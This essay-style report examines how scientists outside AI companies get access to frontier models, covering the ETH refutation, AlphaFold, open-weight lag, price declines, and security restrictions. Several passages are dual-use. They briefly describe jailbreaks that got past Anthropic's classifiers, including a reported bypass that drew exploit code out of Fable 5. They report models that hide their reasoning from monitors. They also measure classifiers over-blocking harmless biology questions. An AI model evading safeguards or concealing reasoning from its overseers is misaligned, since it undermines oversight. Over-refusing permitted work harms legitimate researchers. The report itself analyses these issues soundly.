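### Building on a result

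The best evidence that outsiders can build on a company's result comes from the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of clauses with three variables each can be made true. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false to try. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that no algorithm can do fundamentally better, meaning that every algorithm needs about 2^(cn) steps for some constant c greater than zero. Computer scientists then proved that many other problems are also hard if the hypothesis is true.

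In the last week of October 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic published proofs that the hypothesis is false. OpenAI's algorithm needs roughly 2 to the power n·log log n/√(log n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. As n grows, that exponent eventually falls below any fixed multiple of n, however small, which refutes the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that within days Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs that are easier to follow but give weaker bounds. Lance Fortnow, who wrote the post, recommends starting with O'Donnell's paper to understand the argument. Bernardo Subercaseaux noticed that the result also has a consequence for Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer.

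Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out that the algorithm tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a limitation OpenAI's paper had not stated. No computer could store an input large enough for the new method to help, so the discovery matters for theory but has no practical use in this form. Szeider needed only the published paper and a short Python script. He also confirmed that OpenAI's Lean statement expressed the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound.

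A month after the announcements, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. In their AI statement, which Cook reproduces in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), they say that the main ideas were their own but that they used Astra extensively to learn about the problem and try out constructions. They call it "invaluable" for exploring definitions and proof approaches. This case shows that outsiders can build on a company's result without its unreleased model, though they might have been slower without any frontier model. Expertise mattered too, since the people who responded within days were already specialists in the field. Cohen and Levinthal argued in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) that a firm's ability to use outside knowledge depends largely on what it already knows from related work, and the same presumably applies to a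 mathematics department.

Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample is another kind of follow-up. He showed that a formula that looked miraculous has a fairly natural source: multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic splits into three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. But if the two polynomials share no root, one can still tell which factor is which after a small change to the product. The multiplication can therefore be reversed locally but not globally, as a counterexample requires. The remaining step was to cut the space of pairs down to three dimensions so that the result was ordinary three-dimensional space. For this, Tao used the language of analysis, which suits his background, instead of the usual machinery of algebraic geometry and commutative algebra. He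 too disclosed that he had discussed the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm calculations.

Outsiders can build on published results, but the model's owner can usually do so first. In the October release, OpenAI's model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Previously, no one had been able to exclude zeros from any strip of fixed width. According to Leech and colleagues, four other papers in the same release already cite this result. Another proof in the release, that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two further new results from the same release. OpenAI had therefore built on its new theorems before anyone outside could read them. A number theorist who set out in October to lower the 7/8 bound had about six weeks before the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis made the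 project pointless.

Henry Yuen, a quantum computing theorist, had a milder version of this experience. In 2016 he proved a theorem and left a stronger form open, always meaning to return to it. He writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen) that he tried GPT-5.5 on the problem and it made little progress. A month later OpenAI had a proof. Yuen was pleased that it begins where his paper left off, and he expected to need some time to digest it.

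### AlphaFold's database and AlphaFold 3

The examples so far are all theorems, which people can copy in full. The closest comparison in biology is AlphaFold, whose predictions are useful even to scientists who don't run the model. AlphaFold 2, developed by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Finding a shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2021 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database of predictions, and a year later they expanded it to more than 200 million structures, covering nearly every protein that scientists had catalogued. Biologists can look up these structures in a web browser without paying for computing.

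The Innovation Growth Lab, a group that studies innovation policy, estimated in 2025 that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 increased their submissions of new experimental structures by more than 40%. This suggests that free predictions helped laboratory work instead of replacing it, but it is limited evidence that published results are enough. Scientists chose whether to use AlphaFold, and the more productive groups may have adopted it first. DeepMind had also released the program's code and later allowed free use of its parameters, so the estimate does not separate the effect of the prediction database from the effect of access to the model.

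AlphaFold 3 came closer to testing that. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including potential drugs. DeepMind described it in *Nature* in May 2024 but did not release the code. Scientists could use a web server for non-commercial work, but it was at first limited to ten predictions a day and a short list of small molecules, so chemists could not use it to predict how a new compound would bind to its target. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. Roland Dunbrack, who helped write the letter, had reviewed the paper and said he had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. In November 2024 DeepMind released the code and offered the parameters to academics on request.

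A database works well when its owner can predict the questions and answer them in advance. The list of known proteins is long but finite, and each protein needs only one entry. There are too many possible combinations of a protein and a small molecule to compute them all, so anyone working on a new combination needs to run the model. Much of science also involves questions that no company could have answered beforehand, such as those of a geneticist with new patient data or a physicist whose detector has just produced an odd signal.

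Publication also helped in the second case, where outsiders had neither the model nor an adequate set of results but could still use the published method. By the time DeepMind released the code, Baidu, Chai Discovery and others had built their own versions of AlphaFold 3 using the detailed description in *Nature*. AI companies publish far less detail about the methods behind their frontier models, and even with that detail, rebuilding one would cost far more than a university has.

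### What owners choose to study and publish

Hammersley points out that private laboratories have long done important research. His main example is Bell Labs, the research arm of AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network. Its scientists invented the transistor in 1947 and published freely in academic journals. In 1952 the company held a course on how to make transistors for firms that had paid $25,000 towards a licence. Bell Labs therefore supports the view that science can benefit greatly from a laboratory that few scientists ever enter.

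But AT&T was a regulated monopoly with a steady income from telephone calls, and it had reasons to be generous. The US government had sued it under antitrust law in 1949, and the 1956 settlement forced it to license all its existing patents to American companies without royalties. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and Schnitzer estimated that later inventions building on Bell's patents rose by 17% in the first five years, mostly thanks to young and small firms. They found no increase in telecommunications equipment, where AT&T still controlled the market. Bell had disclosed all these inventions in its patents years before, but outsiders did more with them once they had permission. Nobody needs a licence to use a theorem, so the lesson applies mainly to results that companies can patent, such as drugs and materials.

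The companies' choice of problems is harder to judge. Anthropic has said that its drug discovery programme will focus on neglected diseases, which commercial firms have usually avoided. In mathematics, companies have favoured famous open questions that make good demonstrations. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich, writes that corporations have commercial objectives and that mathematicians never had a reason to expect anything else. He also criticises his own profession, which he says has long rewarded people for the number of papers they publish and now blames machines for being good at producing them.

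Outsiders also hear little about failures. When OpenAI put the cost of each of its ten August theorems at under $2,000, Willison (2026) noticed that it had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. OpenAI disclosed more with its October release, saying that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model produced results on 372 of them, or about 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of those as fully solved, which is about 6% of all the problems. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement had given a success rate of 45%. They also found that OpenAI had published the prompts for only ten of the results, well short of the disclosure AGMAI had asked for a week earlier.

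The 3,600 or so failures are knowledge too. A doctoral student choosing a thesis topic would gain a lot from a list of problems that a very strong model had tried for several hours and failed to solve, with notes on where it got stuck. OpenAI already has this information and could share it with almost no effort. But companies get little publicity from failures, so they lack the incentive that leads them to give away theorems.

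Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the most confident defence of published results in his reply to the Fields medallists, published alongside Doğan's. He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians came to accept computer-assisted proofs, and they accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages and is too long for any individual to absorb fully. They routinely use theorems whose proofs they have never digested. He thinks building on a formally verified machine proof is no different, and that it gives mathematicians more tools.

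He is right about how mathematicians use theorems, as the Riemann hypothesis illustrates. Number theorists had proved many results by assuming it was true, and all of those became unconditional in November, although nobody had read the 17 million lines. The medallists care about the ideas inside a proof, which people apply to other problems, and a certificate from Lean does not supply those ideas. The Lean and Mathlib communities made the same distinction when they certified the proof and looked forward to work that would explain its new ideas.

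Nguyen also compares AI with satellite navigation. Finding longitude was once a great scientific challenge, but GPS now does it for people with no expertise, and nobody regrets that. This comparison fits the case for broad access better than the case for published results. The US government broadcasts the GPS signal for free, and anyone with a cheap receiver can find their own position whenever they need it. Scientists who have only a company's published results depend on the company to choose which problems its AI works on.

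## The case that cheaper and open models will close the gap

A scientist who can only read a company's published results about a model today may be able to use an equally capable one by waiting. Companies put many of their models on sale within months, and the price of a given level of performance then falls. Developers of open-weight models reach the same level a little later, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run their models without permission. On this view, everyone eventually gets the same capability, so the access gap is only a delay. The strength of this argument depends on how long the delay lasts and what scientists lose by waiting.

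### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The estimate with the clearest method comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers measured how long it had been since the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, compared with three in an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025.

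The estimated lag depends on how "significantly" is defined. Because benchmark scores are noisy, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of its data. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have a higher score, the lag grew to six months. By that stricter test, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, has not caught up with Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. Kimi scores 151.6 and Gemini scores 153.5. The average difference in score between open and closed models was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. For a scientist who wants equal performance rather than a near-tie, the six-month figure is probably the better one to use.

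Other estimates range from three to ten months. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Epoch AI also notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The lag in particular skills is often longer than the average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists six to seven months for computer security in October 2026 and about seven for working out from photographs how to assemble furniture. The UK's AI Security Institute found four to seven months in computer security, according to Semafor's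 *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, made the lag look much shorter. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that the model beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of front-end coding. In a broader comparison, it also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40% less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought that benchmarks overstated the model's abilities, and noted that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index lay exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* points out, however, that many people who shape opinion about AI have an incentive to talk open models down.

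Evidence from research itself favours the sceptics. In First Proof's October round, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, while the system built on Kimi K3, a model less than two months older, solved none. This was only one system on a small set of problems, and its software rather than the model may have been at fault, but the result suggests that a short lag on general benchmarks can accompany a much longer one in research-level mathematics.

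### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

To measure how prices fall at constant performance, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracks the price of reaching a given benchmark score over time. It uses what it describes as the largest dataset of current and past prices for running benchmarks, and finds that prices have fallen remarkably fast in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI puts the fall at roughly five to ten times a year, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gave an earlier estimate of at least a tenfold drop over the two years to March 2025, though the rate varied a good deal by task.

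*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) used a different method and found slower price declines. It combined current prices for 318 models with historical records and grouped the models into tiers. The price per token halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. But the models in each tier also improved over that time, so the price of getting the same task done should fall faster than these figures imply.

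Suppose a computation costs $50,000 today and a researcher has a grant of $5,000. If the price falls by a factor of r each year, a task that costs C today will fit a budget of B after log(C/B) / log(r) years, so this researcher would wait log(10) / log(r) years.

| Assumed fall in price | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time until it costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $5,000 | $500 | 1 year |
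| Fivefold a year | $10,000 | $2,000 | 1 year 5 months |
| Halving every 1.10 years (Du, economy models) | $26,600 | $14,200 | 3 years 8 months |
| Halving every 1.55 years (Du, mid-tier models) | $32,000 | $20,400 | 5 years 2 months |

At Denain's rates, the researcher waits about as long as a grant application takes. A larger starting cost adds less to the wait than one might expect. If the Navier–Stokes run cost $2 million, the same $5,000 grant would cover a comparable run in a little under three years at the tenfold rate and in under four at the fivefold rate, as long as somebody sells a model capable of it.

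Du found almost no trend, however, in the price of flagship models, the best available at any given moment. A steady exponential decline explains only about 3% of the variation. He attributes the lack of a trend to reasoning models, which cost on average 31.5 times as much as models that answer directly. Falling prices therefore do much more to give poorer scientists access to last year's best model than to this year's.

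### The minimum spanning tree

Academics can already do leading research with models that anyone can buy. The clearest case concerns the minimum spanning tree problem, which computer science students meet early in their degrees. If a utility wants to connect a group of towns by cable and knows what each possible link would cost, the minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every town. An algorithm has to look at each possible link, so a network with m possible links takes at least on the order of m steps. For decades, nobody knew whether a deterministic algorithm, one that makes no random choices, could always find the tree in time proportional to m.

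The remaining gap was very small. According to lecture notes from the University of Illinois, Karger, Klein and Tarjan had reached linear time in 1995 with an algorithm that makes random choices. Five years later Chazelle found a deterministic one that is slower only by a factor called the inverse Ackermann function, which stays below 5 for any network a computer could store. Then Pettie and Ramachandran designed a deterministic algorithm that they proved to be as fast as possible, though they could not say how fast that was. Because of their work, a proof that some deterministic method needs only about m comparisons between links, up to a constant factor, would settle the question, even without a practical new algorithm.

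Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song gave that proof on 23 November 2026 in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. They credit the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released that month, and describe their own part as "minimal human intellectual intervention". In a statement quoted in Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they say they carefully verified the argument before simplifying and clarifying it. Aaronson adds that his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the problem.

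Other researchers used the result within days. Eriksson gave the first explicit version of the bound, which allowed 944 comparisons per link. *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Zadeh, 2026) lowered this to fewer than 5.824 and proved that some networks require more than 1.641. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path and Minimum Cut, Almost* (Gholami and Hajiaghayi, 2026) used the new algorithm in a nearly linear method for finding a network's minimum cut, the set of links with the smallest total weight whose removal splits the network in two.

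The spanning tree paper is strong evidence that a scientist can solve a famous problem without working for an AI company. It is weaker evidence that everyone will soon be able to. The work relied on a closed frontier model and on specialists who could check and simplify a long proof. Academics who tried the same thing and failed had no reason to announce it. The companies were also still ahead. On the day the paper appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P versus NP that had been open since the late 1970s.

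Researchers may also be able to pool their resources. In a comment on Aaronson's post, the mathematician Pace Nielsen pointed to a website where people contribute money and agents to a joint search for a proof that P ≠ NP. He did not know whether this effort could beat the companies' swarms of agents.

### What scientists gain by holding the weights

A cheaper closed model is still a rented one. An open-weight model has scientific advantages that would remain even if closed models were free.

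Researchers most need control over a model when it is part of the experiment. Styler, a linguist at the University of California, San Diego, argues that researchers who don't control the model are not running controlled experiments and are "just doing vibe science". The historian who had a model sort 50,000 wartime letters could store an open model's weights alongside the letters. A critic could then run exactly the same model ten years later, whatever its maker had done since.

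Some data can't go to an outside company. Researchers who work with patient records often have to use a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that the records never leave. DARE UK, a British programme for research on sensitive data, has been exploring how well open-weight models work inside such systems. These models can help meet data protection rules, and they avoid recurring usage fees. Dartmouth College recommends local models to its researchers for unpublished manuscripts and early ideas, because the text stays on campus. After the dispute over Buckmaster and Alpöge's Codex sessions, mathematicians may also be attracted to local models, which resolve Koukoulopoulos's objection about confidentiality.

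Dartmouth also mentions the absence of token caps, but a local server can produce only so many tokens a day. For a laboratory that shares one machine among thirty people, that limit may be tighter than a subscription's.

Weights alone do not show how a developer made a model. *Who gets to understand AI*, from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, distinguishes open weights from full openness, which also covers the training data, code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training). Ai2 releases all of these for its own models. Most scientists who use AI as a tool can do without the training data, but anyone who wants to know whether a model worked out an answer or had seen it during training needs it.

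None of these advantages requires a model near the frontier. A model that sorts letters accurately remains just as accurate when a better one appears. Open-weight models already do this kind of work well, and their lag behind the frontier matters mainly to people who need the best reasoning available.

### When a few months' delay matters

Waiting does the most harm when many researchers are working from the same list of problems. OpenAI's October release contained results on 372 of them. An open-weight model six months behind would reach that level around April 2027, when its users would find those results already published. In the race over prime gaps, records fell within days, so even a one-month lag would have been decisive.

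The same delay does much less harm to a scientist whose question depends on something nobody else has. A geneticist with samples from 2,000 patients can wait six months for a better model and lose only those six months from a project that may take four years. Most laboratory and field researchers are in a position closer to hers than to a number theorist's, so a short delay probably harms science as a whole less than it harms mathematics.

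### Running a large open model

The open-weight models with the shortest lag are also the hardest to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion, according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough*. Qwen-8B, the small model that fits on a decent laptop, needs about one gigabyte of memory for every billion parameters. At that ratio, Kimi K3 would need about 2,800 gigabytes, which would fill 35 data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each, leaving none for processing text. Compressing the parameters can cut that by half or more, at some risk to quality, but the model would still be far too large for an ordinary laboratory's equipment.

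Someone also has to maintain the machine. ESIIL, an environmental data science centre at the University of Colorado Boulder, says in its guidance that open models are easier to download than to operate. A shared service needs monitoring, user accounts, backups and someone to control costs. Researchers who built a server as a shared utility for academics reported "significant engineering friction" in a talk hosted by the University of Cambridge. Scientists can avoid this work by paying a hosting company to run an open model. They keep the fixed version as long as the host doesn't alter it, but they are again sending their data to an outside company.

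Smaller models cost less to run but are further behind the frontier. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models of a year earlier or less. A department with a server room can therefore be perhaps six months behind the frontier, and a student with a good gaming computer perhaps a year.

### Harder tasks use more tokens

The falling costs in the table help researchers who still want to do the same task when it becomes affordable, but scientists at the frontier usually want to do something harder by then. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, by Denain, replied to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had argued that further progress would depend increasingly on running models for longer on each task, which is expensive. Denain agreed that harder tasks often need more steps, and that users pay for those steps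 every time, whereas a developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers. He disagreed with Ord about how long any particular task stays expensive.

Both can be right, and the effect on science depends on the project. A chemist will soon be able to run a fixed analysis on new compounds cheaply, but for a mathematician, the cost of competing on the hardest open problems may rise faster than token prices fall. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run used roughly four thousand times as many tokens as the Claude run on the Riemann hypothesis a month earlier. Even if token prices fell tenfold every year, it would take more than three and a half years to offset that increase.

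Prices may not keep falling at that rate either. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, which would normally push prices up or make companies ration use.

Heavy spending does not guarantee results. The software developer Ronacher ran a group of Astra agents for 35 hours, using about 4 billion tokens, and says they delivered "absolutely nothing of value". A researcher who can afford only a hundredth of that, but chooses the problem well and checks the work along the way, may be at less of a disadvantage than the difference in budgets suggests.

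### Unreleased models and Chinese weights

Every estimate of the lag compares open-weight models with models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI acknowledges that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, so its figure may understate the gap. If a company's staff use a model for three months before it goes on sale, an open-weight model six months behind the public frontier is nine months behind the one the staff are using. The lag would grow if companies held their best models back for longer. Open-weight developers could also find it harder to keep up, because they cannot use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output, if they cannot query the stronger model.

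The supply of strong open models depends heavily on a few Chinese companies. Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek made most of the high-scoring open-weight models in Epoch AI's data. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an American open-weight model from August 2025, scores 140.8, slightly below a closed OpenAI model from January 2025. A scientist whose employer allowed gpt-oss-120b but no Chinese models would have been about 16 months behind the frontier in May 2026, rather than four to six months. Newer American and European models may have narrowed that difference since.

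Such rules are a real possibility. Stanford HAI describes an American administration increasingly concerned about the security risks of frontier AI and considering how to respond as Chinese developers catch up. Scientists who had already downloaded a model could keep running it if their institution allowed them to, unlike customers of a closed model, but they would stop receiving better ones. The developers could also decide to stop releasing open models. Alibaba sold its earlier Qwen3-Max only through an API, and Moonshot has told investors that it plans to list its shares in Hong Kong, after which shareholders may question giving away its best product.

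## The case for restricting access on security grounds

A model that helps a biologist develop a vaccine can also help somebody develop a weapon. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Researchers developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses both examples to explain why the company blocks many biology questions on Fable, the most capable line of models it sells to the public. Anthropic judges that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user abilities they could not get elsewhere. Computer security poses the same problem, because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws.

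On this view, some unequal access is a fair price for preventing misuse. The trade-off is easiest to state for a single request. Let p be the probability that the person asking means harm, H the harm that a refusal would then prevent, and c the cost of refusing a legitimate scientist. Refusing does more good than harm when

pH > (1 − p)c.

If refusing a malicious request prevents a million times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one causes, it is worth refusing any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being malicious, even though nearly everyone refused will be innocent. But if an attacker can get the same help from another model, refusing prevents almost no harm and still hinders research.

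A company can withdraw a closed model within hours, but nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights, which makes it a harder decision. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

Even a temporary restriction can help if people use the time to prepare. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Defenders can repair a lot of software in a few months. The same delay would probably help less in biology, where a new vaccine or drug usually takes years to develop.

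### How companies restrict access

The simplest restriction is to withhold a model altogether. In a staged release, the company gives a few chosen partners access first and adds others later. The Information reported that Anthropic began this way in April 2026 with Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity capabilities.

A company can also sell a model to everyone but block its use in sensitive fields. Anthropic does this with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. When a classifier detects risky biology, the system passes the request to a weaker model, Opus 5. Classifiers make mistakes, and some users try to get past them with unusual prompts, known as jailbreaks. Anthropic therefore adds a "safety margin" by also blocking some requests that it believes are probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier then usually unlocks only requests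 within this margin.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it blocked almost all biology, so biologists mostly could not use the model. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including mathematicians and programmers.

Under trusted access, vetted users get capabilities that the public version blocks. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anyone can buy Fable, but Mythos is only for security and life-science professionals whom Anthropic has approved. OpenAI planned a similar split for GPT-6 Astra, which it said had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. It would release the model broadly but at first give only trusted testers its strongest cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic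 courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Sharifi set his record on prime gaps with the public version, so a restriction on hacking did not hinder his work.

### Government limits on release

On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. It required a licence before Anthropic could export or transfer either model or give any foreign person access, anywhere in the world, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. If it had been able to check, the order would have divided access within laboratories by nationality,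 so that an American chemist could have used a model that her German postdoc could not.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models given the same task, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could all produce the demonstration. If so, the withdrawal prevented very little harm, although Anthropic had a commercial interest in reaching that conclusion. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that officials also worried more broadly that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse advanced models.

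The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which affects scientists who write their own analysis software.

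Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order arbitrary because the government had no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous and acted only after people were using the model. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic agrees that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law setting out a transparent process based on technical facts.

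At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to around 20 companies that officials had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It released the model broadly on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). A delay of 13 days matters little to most research. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI nevertheless objected to making such approval the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them.

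In August the administration reportedly finished a framework for reviewing later frontier models but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it is unclear which models the framework covers or whether a company may share a covered model with other governments. A research group outside the United States that is planning next year's work around an American model cannot know whether a review will delay it.

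### Withheld models and withheld findings

Mills reported in November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release the models they use internally. They worry about malicious users, but her sources also said that the models are difficult or impossible to control in internal tests and that the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Staff and outside researchers have debated whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and whether to train new ones at all. One idea is to give outsiders products for science, mathematics and other fields without releasing the underlying models.

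Keeping the models internal would make permanent an access gap that is now often temporary, and it might not make anyone much safer. Mills says unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, and an Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If the danger lies in how a model behaves, it remains while staff run the model on hard problems for days at a time, so outsiders would lose the benefits and still bear part of the risk.

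Companies can also withhold what a model discovers. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers at the two companies, working separately with unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The US government's newer post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and are not affected. Both companies expect to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

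Secrecy is easy to justify here, because a published method could help attackers before most organisations had switched. Anthropic had published a less dangerous discovery in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

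The December decision prevents cryptographers from checking the findings or building on them, so the argument that published results are enough does not apply. Both companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Yet they defend their own research by arguing that people come to trust cryptographic systems that survive repeated attempts to break them. Academic cryptographers make many of those attempts, and may now be unable to get help from the best models.

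### Refusals in biology and chemistry

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test from June 2026, is a rare measurement of how often safeguards block harmless work. Fable 5 received 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 in each of eight subjects, and its safeguards blocked 43 of them (36%), including one about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fable 5's safeguards blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 in virology, nine in college chemistry and eight in college medicine, but none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security.

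Fifteen questions per subject are too few to give precise block rates, and exam questions differ from research tasks. But the classifier blocked school biology at least as readily as virology, so it was clearly reacting to the subject more than to any danger. Blocked questions in this test also returned an error message instead of an answer from a weaker model, and a single such error can stop an agent's whole run on a long task.

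In August Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related interventions by about 85% in the company's own tests. Students, patients and doctors benefited most. The system still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Later that month the company introduced a discounted plan for scientists, which also limited biologists and chemists to Opus models.

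How much those scientists lose depends on how much worse Opus is than the model they cannot use. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests how well agents carry out scientific work, Anthropic reported scores of 29.0% for Opus 5 and 24.7% for Fable 5, a difference within the margin of error. Fable 5.1, released in September, scored 52.6%. Scientists using Opus instead of Fable therefore lost little on this kind of work in the summer but a great deal by the autumn. The difference may be larger than these scores show, because Anthropic tested both Fable models with their safeguards on, and Opus did some of the biology tasks in their place.

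Protein design gives a more direct measure. Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 targets, a first step in developing many drugs. Two outside organisations tested the designs in the laboratory, and nearly half worked. Anthropic puts the typical success rate at 10–15%. Biologists without approval for Mythos do not have this help.

The companies still use the models they withhold from others. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reports that Anthropic has its own biology laboratory and is expanding its drug programme. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that the company also used an internal model to make more than 30 open-source programs for predicting and designing biological molecules run about four times as fast on average. Anthropic is releasing the improved code, so outside biologists benefit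 too. But an academic group working on the same drug targets as Anthropic now has to ask a competitor for permission to use the best tool.

### Who passes the vetting

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to have a verifiable identity and organisation, and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. The organisation must have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person who oversees access. It must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. It must also cover OpenAI's losses if somebody breaks the terms, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to this. OpenAI may end access without a refund.

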